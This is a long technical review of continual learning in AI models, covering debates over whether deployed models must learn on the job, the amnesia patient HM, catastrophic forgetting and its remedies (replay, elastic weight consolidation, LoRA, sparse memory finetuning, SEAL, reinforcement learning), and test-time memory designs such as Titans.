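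The larger problem was that the models didn't improve beyond the abilities they had on the first day. Patel's human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and changing how they worked. He concluded that people are useful mainly because they can "build up context, interrogate their own failures" and get a little better with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

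Patel compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by passing notes from one student to the next. The teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. The comparison is persuasive for skills that are hard to put into words, but less so for the analyst's sales reports, where one written line solves the problem.

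Patel did see models improve within a session. After he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next one, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can compress a long session into a summary to save space. Patel found that it would then often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

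Patel's argument was partly a reply to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had appeared on the podcast. Bricken thought that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled, because it is fairly easy to collect training data on each task. Patel answered that a model might do many parts of a job reasonably well and still be unable to work as an employee. He thought that without further progress, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

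In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it but not with its diagnosis. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considered these differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He also thought some simple further training would probably solve Patel's transcript problem. He believed something other than learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. At the time, they couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours, which is too short for a person to learn much about a job.

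Patel's rating of five out of ten is one user's opinion of models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. His point about improvement is less dated, because even a more capable model doesn't improve with practice if nothing carries over between sessions.

### Learning that engineers do for the machine

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. A toddler with a new toy can try things at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or daydream about what to do with it, and she switches between these ways of learning by herself. For an AI model, engineers choose and clean the data, decide which kind of training comes next and check the results. The paper describes learning in AI as "outsourced" to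 human experts.

They argue that this makes AI systems unreliable. A model is trained on a fixed collection of data and then used in situations that differ from it. More data can't fully solve this, because some rare cases will always be missing and the world keeps changing. Engineers can train the model further on data from its new setting, but that takes human work and may not succeed. Animals, by contrast, can learn from whatever they find in a new environment.

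Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts:

- System A learns by observation, as infants do when they learn the sounds of their native language.
- System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as children do when they learn to walk.
- System M decides when to use each kind of learning. It relies on signals such as uncertainty or the size of prediction errors, and it can replay experiences from a memory store.

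Language models already use the first two kinds of learning, but in a fixed order, text prediction and then reinforcement learning. The authors suggest imitating evolution to create a System M that could manage this by itself. Each candidate design would live through a simulated lifetime of learning, and the best would shape the next generation. Each lifetime gives only one result, so this could take millions of lifetimes. The authors call their design a tentative blueprint and report no experiment with it.

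Their argument is mainly about what a machine needs to work reliably in a changing world, and it is less convincing as a claim about what intelligence is. The statement that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" is true only if in-context learning doesn't count. They mention methods that adapt a model while it runs, but dismiss them as "minor variations" on a rigid system, compared with children, who learn a whole language. That comparison is demanding because a released model already speaks the language, as does an adult starting a new job, who mostly needs to learn how one workplace operates.

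### Whether a long context would be enough

People who doubt that continual learning is necessary can agree that workers need months of experience, but deny that the experience has to change a model's weights. Patel himself set out their reasoning in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He estimates that models learn about a million times less efficiently than people during training, but a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at this. If a new employee takes six months to become productive, a large enough context window could hold those six months of experience.

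Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argues that models may achieve a lot by learning within the context. According to an article in Transformer, he said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". The article also quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who expects larger versions of existing systems to become indistinguishable from human learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims more modestly that models could transform society without continual learning, which could be true even if such models never met a strict definition of AGI.

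Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through 15 million words, or about 20 million tokens, in 125 working days. A context window that could hold all of this would be roughly ten times the size of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and, with ordinary attention, would take about a hundred times as much computation. Few people read all day, so the text in many office jobs would fit into a much smaller window, but video of meetings and screens would take up far more space.

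Patel's main objection is about how a model would become good enough at learning from its context. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can check. Patel argues that tasks must also be "grindable", meaning many copies of the model can attempt the same task in parallel, each from an identical starting point. Programming meets both conditions. A developer can remove a feature from software, have a thousand copies of the model try to restore it, and test every result.

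Online shopping is just as easy to check, because the right item either arrives or doesn't. But a thousand copies of a model can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build replicas of popular websites for models to practise on, but this currently takes a lot of work. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to learn to use a computer than to write code.

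For many other kinds of work, nobody can build a replica. An election, a court case or the founding of a company happens once, and the result may take months or years. AI companies are betting that practice on repeatable tasks will produce a model that can learn almost anything within a session. Patel's example is a model that enters Texas politics in 1948 and gives better advice on winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson could. He considers it an open question whether training generalises that far.

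Patel does see one reason for doubt in Amodei's remark to him that models may do worse with long contexts if they were trained on shorter ones. If abilities don't carry over reliably from short contexts to long ones, Patel reasons, they may not carry over from office tasks to building a business. This is weak evidence at best, as Patel partly admits, because Amodei was explaining a technical problem that training on longer contexts might fix.

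Patel also thinks that what a model learns in context has to go back into its weights. He says that between 30% and 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and that little of this work improves the model. A context that keeps growing with every user would become unmanageable. People compress their experience rather than keep a complete record of it, and he believes this helps them generalise.

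These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. The shortage of repeatable practice is a reason to want models that learn a lot from a little experience, wherever they store what they learn. Patel considers training the weights a million times less efficient than human learning, and six months of one employee's experience would provide very little data for it. Combining the experience of millions of users could make up for this when they all need the same skill, but it would not help with facts about a single company, such as which regional office sends in faulty figures. The experiment by O'Neill and colleagues with invented facts suggests that the context or a notes file may be a better place for those.

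### Intelligence in people with amnesia

The patient HM provides a human comparison. Brain surgery for epilepsy at age 27 left him with severe anterograde amnesia, meaning he could form almost no new memories. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation. Evidently, a person can lose most of the ability to form new memories and still reason well, at least as IQ tests measure it.

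This result is limited evidence because most standard intelligence tests are what Legg and Hutter call static, meaning they set one-off problems and don't directly measure how well a person learns over time. In a dynamic test, the tester would give feedback after each problem and see how the person adapted. Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to learn, as Chollet and Wang do, can reply that HM's IQ test left out much of what he had lost.

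HM also had 27 years of ordinary learning before his operation. His case shows that a person can keep using abilities without forming new memories, but not that he could have gained them that way. This matters less for a frozen language model, since its training takes the place of those 27 years.

Milner, Suzanne Corkin and Hans-Lukas Teuber reported in 1968 that HM had a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays. He went there every weekday but couldn't describe the place or his work. Epilepsy may also have limited his choices, but a person who can't remember yesterday's instructions would struggle in most jobs, whatever his IQ.

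Commenting on Patel's 2025 essay, Greenblatt distinguishes intelligence that shows quickly, as in an IQ test, from intelligence that shows only over a long period of feedback, as when a person learns a job. The two are closely related in most people, but the distinction fits HM, who kept the first and lost much of the second. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are also relatively worse at the second.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. HM could still get better at mirror tracing with practice, whereas a frozen model without notes keeps nothing between sessions. Transformer compares Claude, with its database of saved chats, to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. But a model has an advantage over a person who relies on notes, because it can read several novels' worth of text at the start of a session. A person who had to reread six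 months of notes every morning would have no time left for work.

Amnesia therefore shows that people can reason without forming new memories, but also that an intelligent person may be unable to do most jobs. An AI system with the same impairment could translate a contract or check a proof, because everything it needs is in its input. To take over the analyst's reports, it would also need to know on Friday what she told it on Monday. OpenAI's definition would exclude the system if most valuable work is like those reports and neither notes nor a long context can make up for the missing memory.

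## Experiments on training a model further without erasing what it knows

The main obstacle to updating a model's weights is catastrophic forgetting. In McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 addition experiment, a small network first learned all 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, then trained on the 17 that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research on the problem, reports that within five rounds of training on the twos, the network's score on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth.

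People also forget old material when they learn new material, but more gradually than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The people forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a neural network a similar task, and it recalled almost none of the old pairs by the stage at which people still recalled about half. They tried adding units, taking smaller training steps, training for longer on the old pairs and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough to solve the problem.

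*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same weakness in networks that studied items one after another, as people do in laboratory tests of recognition. The networks quickly forgot items they had learned well. They also had trouble telling studied items from new ones, and more learning often made this worse, whereas people usually improve with more learning. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network that had already learned other material, but none solved both problems.

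A network can score zero on old material and still retain some knowledge of it. These experiments counted an answer as forgotten if the output was too far from the correct one. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and found that relearning was often very quick. According to French, however, later work showed that some forgetting is deeper. The difference matters because a short refresher can repair shallow forgetting.

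### Why shared weights cause forgetting

McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff suspected that a network forgets because it stores everything it learns in the same set of weights. Sharing weights also lets the network generalise. A lookup table with a separate entry for each sum wouldn't lose 3 + 1 when someone entered 3 + 2, but it couldn't answer a sum that nobody had entered.

One can picture all of a model's weights as a single point on a landscape. Each round of training moves that point. French describes evidence that the landscape has "weight cliffs", where even a small move ruins earlier learning.

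Many early remedies therefore tried to make different inputs use different parts of the network. French's method, activation sharpening, makes the most active units slightly more active for each input and damps the others. Fewer units contribute to each answer, so learning a new example interferes with fewer old ones. The method reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many patterns to learn, but such sparse coding tends to generalise less well.

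McRae and Hetherington found a more encouraging result in 1993. If a network first trained on a random sample from a highly regular subject, later learning in that subject no longer caused catastrophic forgetting, because new examples resembled old ones. The experiments below show that large language models are not immune to forgetting, even though language is quite regular and they have trained on an enormous sample of it.

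### Replaying old data

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to mix old training examples with the new ones, which researchers call replay or rehearsal. Each training step then averages the weight updates computed from the new and old examples. If a change would improve results on the new examples but worsen them on the old ones, the two updates partly cancel, and training continues until it finds weights that work for both.

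French describes a parallel in rats. Researchers taught them to press a lever for food that arrived after 40 seconds, then changed the delay to 8 seconds and back again. Readjusting to 40 seconds took the rats as long as adjusting to 8 had, as if they had kept nothing from the first training. Other rats learned both delays at once, with food arriving sometimes after 8 seconds and sometimes after 40. They could later switch quickly between the two, even after a long period with only one.

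Replay works well, but it needs more training time and storage as the number of tasks grows. If every task gets an equal share of the training, a model learning its hundredth task spends 99% of its time on the previous 99. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, call replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored material has to grow in proportion. Language models go through several rounds of training for different purposes, so a developer also has to decide how much of each round to rehearse. Someone adapting another company's model may not have the original data.

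A model can generate a substitute for the missing data. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions LAMOL, a method in which a language model writes imitation examples of its earlier tasks and trains on them along with the new ones. Another method, Learning without Forgetting, records how the old model responds to the new data and trains the updated model to respond similarly. Both methods save storage, but they can only preserve what the old model still gets right.

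### Penalising changes to important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a method that needs no old examples during the new training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works in three steps:

1. Train the network on the old task and record the final weights, θ*.
2. Estimate how much each weight matters to the old task, and call this number Fᵢ for weight i.
3. Train on the new task, but add a penalty for moving the important weights.

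The quantity that training now reduces is

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_new is the error on the new task and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ comes from a statistical quantity known as the Fisher information. Near the best weights for the old task, it measures how steeply the old error curves upwards when weight i moves. The penalty acts like a set of springs that pull each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most.

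A network with a single weight, θ, shows what the penalty does. Let the error on the old task be ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the error on the new task be ½(θ − 2)², which is lowest at θ = 2. The old error has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so F = 1. Training with the penalty minimises ½(θ − 2)² + (λ/2)θ², which is lowest at θ = 2/(1 + λ).

| λ | Final θ | Old task's error | New task's error |
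|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

Plain training reduces the error on the new task to zero but leaves an error of 2 on the old one. With λ = 1, each task has an error of 0.5. The penalty spreads the error across both tasks but can't eliminate it, because no single value of θ gives zero error on both.

With more weights, a network may learn the new task without getting worse at the old one. If the old task doesn't use a second weight, that weight's F is zero and training can change it freely. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on large networks having so many weights that a good solution to the new task probably lies close to the old weights.

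EWC can still miss such a solution. The two-weight network described earlier learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1) and then had to output 3 for (1, 0). Weights of 3 and −1 give both answers. The old answer depends only on the sum of the weights, so w₁ could rise safely if w₂ fell by the same amount. But EWC has a separate spring for each weight and does not account for how the weights work together, so it pulls each one back towards 1. With λ = 1, training ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and the network wrongly outputs 3 for the old input and 2 for the new one. Replaying the old example would have found the right weights.

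Kirkpatrick and colleagues' main test used images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they applied one random shuffle of the pixels to every image, which made the task as hard as the original but required a different solution. With plain training, the network forgot earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the old task but left the network too little freedom to learn the next. With EWC, the network learned a series of tasks with only modest growth in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a replication that reuses the original title, also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

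A harder test used sets of ten Atari video games, which an agent played in turn and sometimes returned to. Each game was worth up to one point, with the full point given for playing at human level or better, for a maximum total of ten. Without EWC, the agent never learned to play more than one game and its total stayed below one point, while with EWC it learned several. The agent also had a few weights reserved for each game, a way of recognising which game it was playing, and a short-term store of recent play for each game, so its performance didn't depend on the penalty alone.

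The method stores two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance, so training a language model with 7 billion weights requires storing 14 billion more numbers. Estimating the importances also requires data that represent what the model should keep, which for a general-purpose assistant is nearly everything it can do.

### Adding or isolating capacity

A developer can also freeze the existing weights and train new ones for each new task. Progressive networks, introduced in 2016, do this by adding a set of units each time. The new units can use the old units' outputs but can't change them, so performance on the old tasks stays the same. But the network grows with each task, and a person or program has to choose which part to use for each request.

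LoRA add-ons apply a similar idea to language models but require far fewer resources. Keeping a separate add-on for each task works when a developer can tell the tasks apart. It works less well for general experience, because a lesson from one request might be useful in many later ones. A single add-on that keeps learning can forget what it learned earlier, and merging its changes into the main model can disrupt what the model already knew.

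O-LoRA tries to prevent such clashes by limiting each new task's changes to directions in the network's internal space that are roughly independent of those used by earlier tasks. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* is more selective. It looks for the existing weights that matter for a given kind of thinking and updates only those. Both approaches need enough room within these limits to learn the new task. Biderman and colleagues summed up the problem in the title of their 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

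### Loss of plasticity

A network that has forgotten nothing may still have lost some of its ability to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024) by training networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. In each task, a network learned to tell apart pictures of two things, such as two kinds of animal. The researchers measured how well it learned each new pair, not whether it remembered the old ones. Accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the two-thousandth, roughly the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers.

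After long training, many of the networks' units had stopped responding to any input, so training could no longer improve them. The weights had grown large, so updates of the usual size had less effect, and the remaining units had become less varied. A new network starts with small random weights and varied units, but standard training has no way to restore that variety once it is lost.

Dohare and his colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which does restore it. During ordinary training, the method continually estimates how useful each unit is, based on how active it is and how strongly it affects later units. At regular intervals it replaces a tiny share of the least useful units with new ones. A new unit's incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights are zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's answers. The method also protects new units from replacement for a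 while, because they would otherwise look useless and be removed at once. Networks trained this way kept learning well over thousands of tasks.

The networks were small, and nobody knows how quickly a large language model would lose plasticity under years of updates. Replacing a useful unit by mistake would also do much more damage in a model trained on trillions of words. But the result shows why testing only for forgetting isn't enough, since a network whose units have mostly stopped responding might retain old tasks only because it barely learns new ones.

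### Changing a few memory slots at a time

Research on further training of language models has grown quickly since 2025, mostly with models far smaller than frontier models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with 1.3 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020. But their test included an unusually long series of updates, in which they taught the model 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz, one after another, using a batch of differently worded versions of each fact.

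Their model replaces one of its ordinary layers with a memory layer, a table of a million slots that each hold 1,024 trainable numbers. For every token, the model looks up a few dozen slots at a time and combines their contents, leaving the rest of the table unused. The slots are part of the weights and change only when a developer trains them, unlike memory modules that update during use.

Updating every slot that a new fact activates still causes a lot of forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore choose slots with a formula from document search, which finds words that are frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. The score of a slot is

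(its share of all lookups for the new fact) × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, 1,000 in this case, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 reference batches. Its score is 0.05 × log(1), which is zero, so it stays frozen. A slot with 2% of the lookups that appears in only nine reference batches scores 0.02 × log(100.1), or about 0.09. Training then changes the 500 slots with the highest scores and nothing else.

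Lin and colleagues measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions unrelated to the new facts. After the model was trained on the 1,000 facts, its score had fallen by 89% when training could change every weight and by 71% with LoRA. With sparse memory fine-tuning it fell by 11%, though the model had learned the new facts equally well. In a separate test, the model was trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, again in sequence, and it also forgot less with the sparse method.

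The percentages look more dramatic than the underlying scores. Even before forgetting anything, the ordinary 1.3-billion-weight model appears to have scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, so all the methods started from a low level. Lin and colleagues used a different optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights) for the sparse method because it worked best there, but the method kept its advantage in a test where all methods used the same one. The choice of slots also matters, since training all the weights of the memory-layer model caused severe forgetting.

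The result seems to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a small model could answer at most 46% of questions about earlier facts after learning only twenty. Part of the explanation may be that they used invented facts, whereas a model may already partly know real trivia and need only a small change to answer correctly. Lin and colleagues found that changing 25 slots was enough for the model to answer that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. Full fine-tuning also did well on the 1,000 trivia facts, and most of the damage was to other knowledge.

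The method requires a model with a memory layer, which most released models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models after their initial training. It again finds rapid learning with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged the model's performance on school mathematics problems. All these experiments concern facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that searching stored documents is already a good solution for those. They hope the same approach will help a model become better at programming through experience, but they didn't test this.

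### Models that write their own training data

How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how the training text presents it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) have the model write its own training text. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which for factual material is a list of the passage's implications. SEAL then trains the model on this list with a LoRA update.

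The model learns to write better self-edits by trial and error:

1. It writes several self-edits for the same passage.
2. A separate update applies each one to a copy of the model.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the self-edit that produced the best copy, and so becomes more likely to write similar ones.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, after two rounds of this practice, each with 50 passages. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage. In the left column, each update covers one passage and starts from the same model. In the right column, a single update covers 200 passages.

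| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's implications, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so most of the gain came from how the training text was worded. After practice, the small model wrote training text at least as useful as that of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It still got more than half of the questions wrong, although it could easily understand the passages when they were in its context.

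Neither column tests continual learning, because no update is followed by another. Zweiger and colleagues therefore updated one model on a series of new passages, retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its performance on those passages gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL has no protection against forgetting, and during practice it rewards a self-edit only for what the model learns about the current passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest also penalising self-edits that damage earlier knowledge.

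Practice is slow too. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and examining a whole copy of the model. With five self-edits for each of 50 passages, one round would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. Every passage also needs a set of questions with known answers, which the analyst is unlikely to write each time she corrects a report.

SEAL can also choose how to train on a new kind of puzzle. In a small experiment with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, it selected settings such as the learning rate and ways to create extra examples by rotating or flipping the originals. The success rate was 72.5%, compared with 20% before it had practiced choosing settings and zero for in-context learning. Settings chosen by people achieved 100%, but the researchers had picked only puzzles that such settings could solve. Each puzzle had its own update,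 so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could keep what it learned.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Most of the methods so far use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce text supplied to it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Several groups have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, even when both methods teach the new task equally well.

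Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested older abilities such as general knowledge and programming. When models were equally skilled at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their older abilities than those trained without it. The amount of forgetting depended closely on how far training had shifted the model's answers on the new task, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ.

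Suppose a model answers a type of question using method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only B and C give correct answers. Reinforcement that favours correct answers can keep B three times as common as C, so the model uses B 75% of the time and C 25%. If the supplied examples all use C, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards using C every time. Both models are then always right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.92 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. The larger shift requires larger changes to shared weights, which are more likely to disturb other things the model has learned.

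Reinforcement learning may therefore not be essential for limiting forgetting. In a small experiment with images, Shenfeld and his colleagues constructed supervised examples that required the smallest possible shift in the model's behavior, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The practical advantage of reinforcement learning is that it keeps the model close to its existing behavior without anyone having to work out the ideal examples.

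The main experiments in *RL's Razor* each added one skill to the original model. Lai and colleagues (2025) came closer to continual learning by training a 7-billion-weight model that handles images and text on seven tasks in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of the earlier tasks, while reinforcement learning performed nearly as well as training on all seven together. Seven tasks is still few compared with the number of corrections an assistant might receive in a week.

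Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each answer, but often there is only an example of what to do. Self-distillation lets a model learn from such an example while still using its own answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question together with a worked example, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This builds into the model's weights what it could already do with the example in its context.

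Researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, it learned each skill without a marked decline in the others, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it lost earlier skills as it learned new ones. Self-distillation takes more computation because the model has to write answers during training. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its context, and it worked less well with a smaller model that was weak at this. This gives some reason to expect better results with frontier-size models, but the experiment doesn't show that the method would keep working over hundreds of updates.

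However, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the comparison discussed earlier, found that distillation had difficulty replacing out-of-date facts. Keeping a model close to its old answers helps when those answers are still right. But if the analyst's company switches from euros to dollars, the assistant has to stop using euros, even though earlier training reinforced it.

### Where the damage occurs

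Two papers from October 2026 trace forgetting to different parts of a language model. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) examines the weight matrices, the tables of numbers that transform one layer's activity into the next. Each matrix can be split into independent directions, some of which have a much stronger effect than others. Supervised fine-tuning concentrates its changes on the strongest directions, while reinforcement learning and distillation from the model's own answers largely avoid them. This may be another way of describing why these two methods cause less forgetting.

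The paper's method, Subspace Tuning, applies the same constraint to any kind of training. It keeps only the part of each update that affects the weakest directions, so the strong ones don't change. Models still learned the new task well with as much as 99% of the space protected. Forgetting decreased as models and datasets grew, and almost disappeared in the largest models tested. If this holds at frontier size, small experiments would overstate how much large models forget.

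*A Deafening Silence* (2026) finds that most of the damage occurs in the final step, where the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. If the new training text is in Korean, most English words never appear in it, and every training step lowers their scores very slightly. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, divides each change by the typical size of recent changes to the same weight. If those changes are consistently about 0.001, dividing by 0.001 gives about 1, so Adam turns a negligible change into a full-sized step. After thousands of steps, the model has become much worse at producing words that the new text did not contain.

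A one-line change to the optimiser reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven of eight settings, with models from 160 million to 12 billion weights. Training in the eighth was unstable. The change didn't slow learning of new material. Combined with replay, it reduced forgetting by about 80% in one test with Korean text. Repairing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5%, so the change has to be in place from the start.

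The two explanations are compatible if they apply to different kinds of training. Training a model on a new language leaves much of its vocabulary unused, while training it on mathematics written in English leaves far less unused. The optimiser change would then protect a model when the text is unfamiliar, and limits on the strong directions would matter more when the words are familiar but the task is new. Neither explanation shows that a model can keep learning indefinitely, because damage may still build up over many updates even if a method reduces the damage from each one.

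*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measures this accumulation. Developers often compress a released model by rounding each weight to one of a few values, so all weights within a small range become the same value. The paper's method trains the model by moving weights only within these ranges, which leaves the released file unchanged. After four updates, the model could still recall 31% of what it had initially recalled from the first. Each update also had only about 82.5% as much room for learning as the one before. At that rate, without a way to consolidate what the model has learned, 90% of its capacity would be gone after twelve updates, or about three months for an assistant that learned from its user once a week.

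## Experiments on networks that update a memory while they run

The training methods described so far all need someone to prepare examples and start a training run. Several research groups have instead built networks in which some of the weights change automatically as the model reads. Researchers call this test-time training, because "test time" means the period when a model is in use. If the analyst corrected such an assistant early in a long session, the correction could change the model's weights and still have an effect after the model could no longer access her original words.

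These designs can reduce the computation needed to process long texts, and one of them seems to reduce forgetting within a single context. The results are much weaker evidence of lasting memory, because the memory updates normally disappear when the context ends.

### The Titans update rule

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe a design from Google Research with two kinds of memory. Attention handles the recent text, while a small additional network, the memory module, stores information from older text. As the model reads, it turns each token into a key and a value, two lists of numbers that work roughly like a label and the content filed under it. A training step then adjusts the memory module, M, so that the key k produces the value v. The error to reduce is

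ℓ(M) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

A larger error changes the memory more, so surprising text leaves a stronger trace. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to how people remember events that violate their expectations.

The simplest memory is a single number, M, which the model multiplies by the key. Let the key be 1 and the step size 0.25. The slope of the error is then 2(M − v), and each update subtracts a quarter of this slope from M. Suppose the model reads the value 3 twice and then −1, all for the same key.

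| Value to store | M before | Slope | M after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −3 | 2.25 |
| −1 | 2.25 | 6.5 | 0.625 |

After two updates, M is close to 3. The conflicting value then changes M to 0.625, so the memory has lost most of the old value without learning the new one. The interference that causes catastrophic forgetting can therefore occur here too.

The full rule adds two terms, momentum and decay:

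Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Sₜ = βₜSₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Sₜ is the change from the latest token and ηₜ is the step size. The momentum, βₜ, sets how much of the previous change carries over. The model uses momentum because an important event may be surprising only at its start, and the model should also store what comes next. With a momentum of 0.5, the second update in the table would have taken M to 3.

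The decay, αₜ, sets how much of the memory fades at each step. With a decay of 0.5 and no momentum, the third update would have taken M to −0.5, much closer to the new value. Decay would help if the analyst's company switched from euros to dollars, but it shrinks the whole memory, so it would also weaken what the model had stored about her other preferences. The network recalculates all three settings as it reads, having learned during its original training when to keep information and when to let it fade.

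A real memory module has many weights and can hold many pairs. To retrieve something, the model turns the current text into a query and runs it through the memory without changing the memory. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning from recorded data, summarises three ways to connect the memory to the rest of the network. The memory's output can join the text that attention processes, the memory's output can adjust the output of attention, or the memory can be a separate layer before attention.

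### Tests of Titans and an independent version

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights on up to 30 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At the largest size, the three versions of Titans had perplexities between 18.6 and 19.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 25.2 for a standard attention-based model. But Gated DeltaNet-H2, which combines attention with a simpler updating memory, also reached 19.9, which means much of the improvement wasn't unique to Titans.

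The differences were larger in needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must find a short item hidden in a long, irrelevant text. When the item was a number in a text of 16,000 tokens, the version of Titans that adds memory to the context found it 97.4% of the time. Three earlier designs with updating memories found the number at most 5.4% of the time. The comparison did not include a standard model with full attention over the whole text, and such models are good at finding exact items.

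Titans also did well on BABILong, a benchmark that requires a model to combine facts scattered through very long documents. A small version fine-tuned for the task outperformed GPT-4, which had no such tuning.

Removing the decay term, which makes the memory module gradually forget, lowered its accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%. It makes sense that forgetting helps a memory of fixed size, because old material that no longer matters takes up room.

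Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), at Sapienza University of Rome, wrote their own version of Google's Titans for *Titans Revisited* because Google's code wasn't public and the original paper left several design choices unclear. Their results were mixed. When they hid words in news articles, the full design guessed 5.51% of them correctly, compared with 5.23% without the memory and 5.58% for an ordinary baseline. In a film recommendation test, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, slightly below the 0.45 of an established system. The memory helped mostly by making up for the damage from cutting the text into short chunks.

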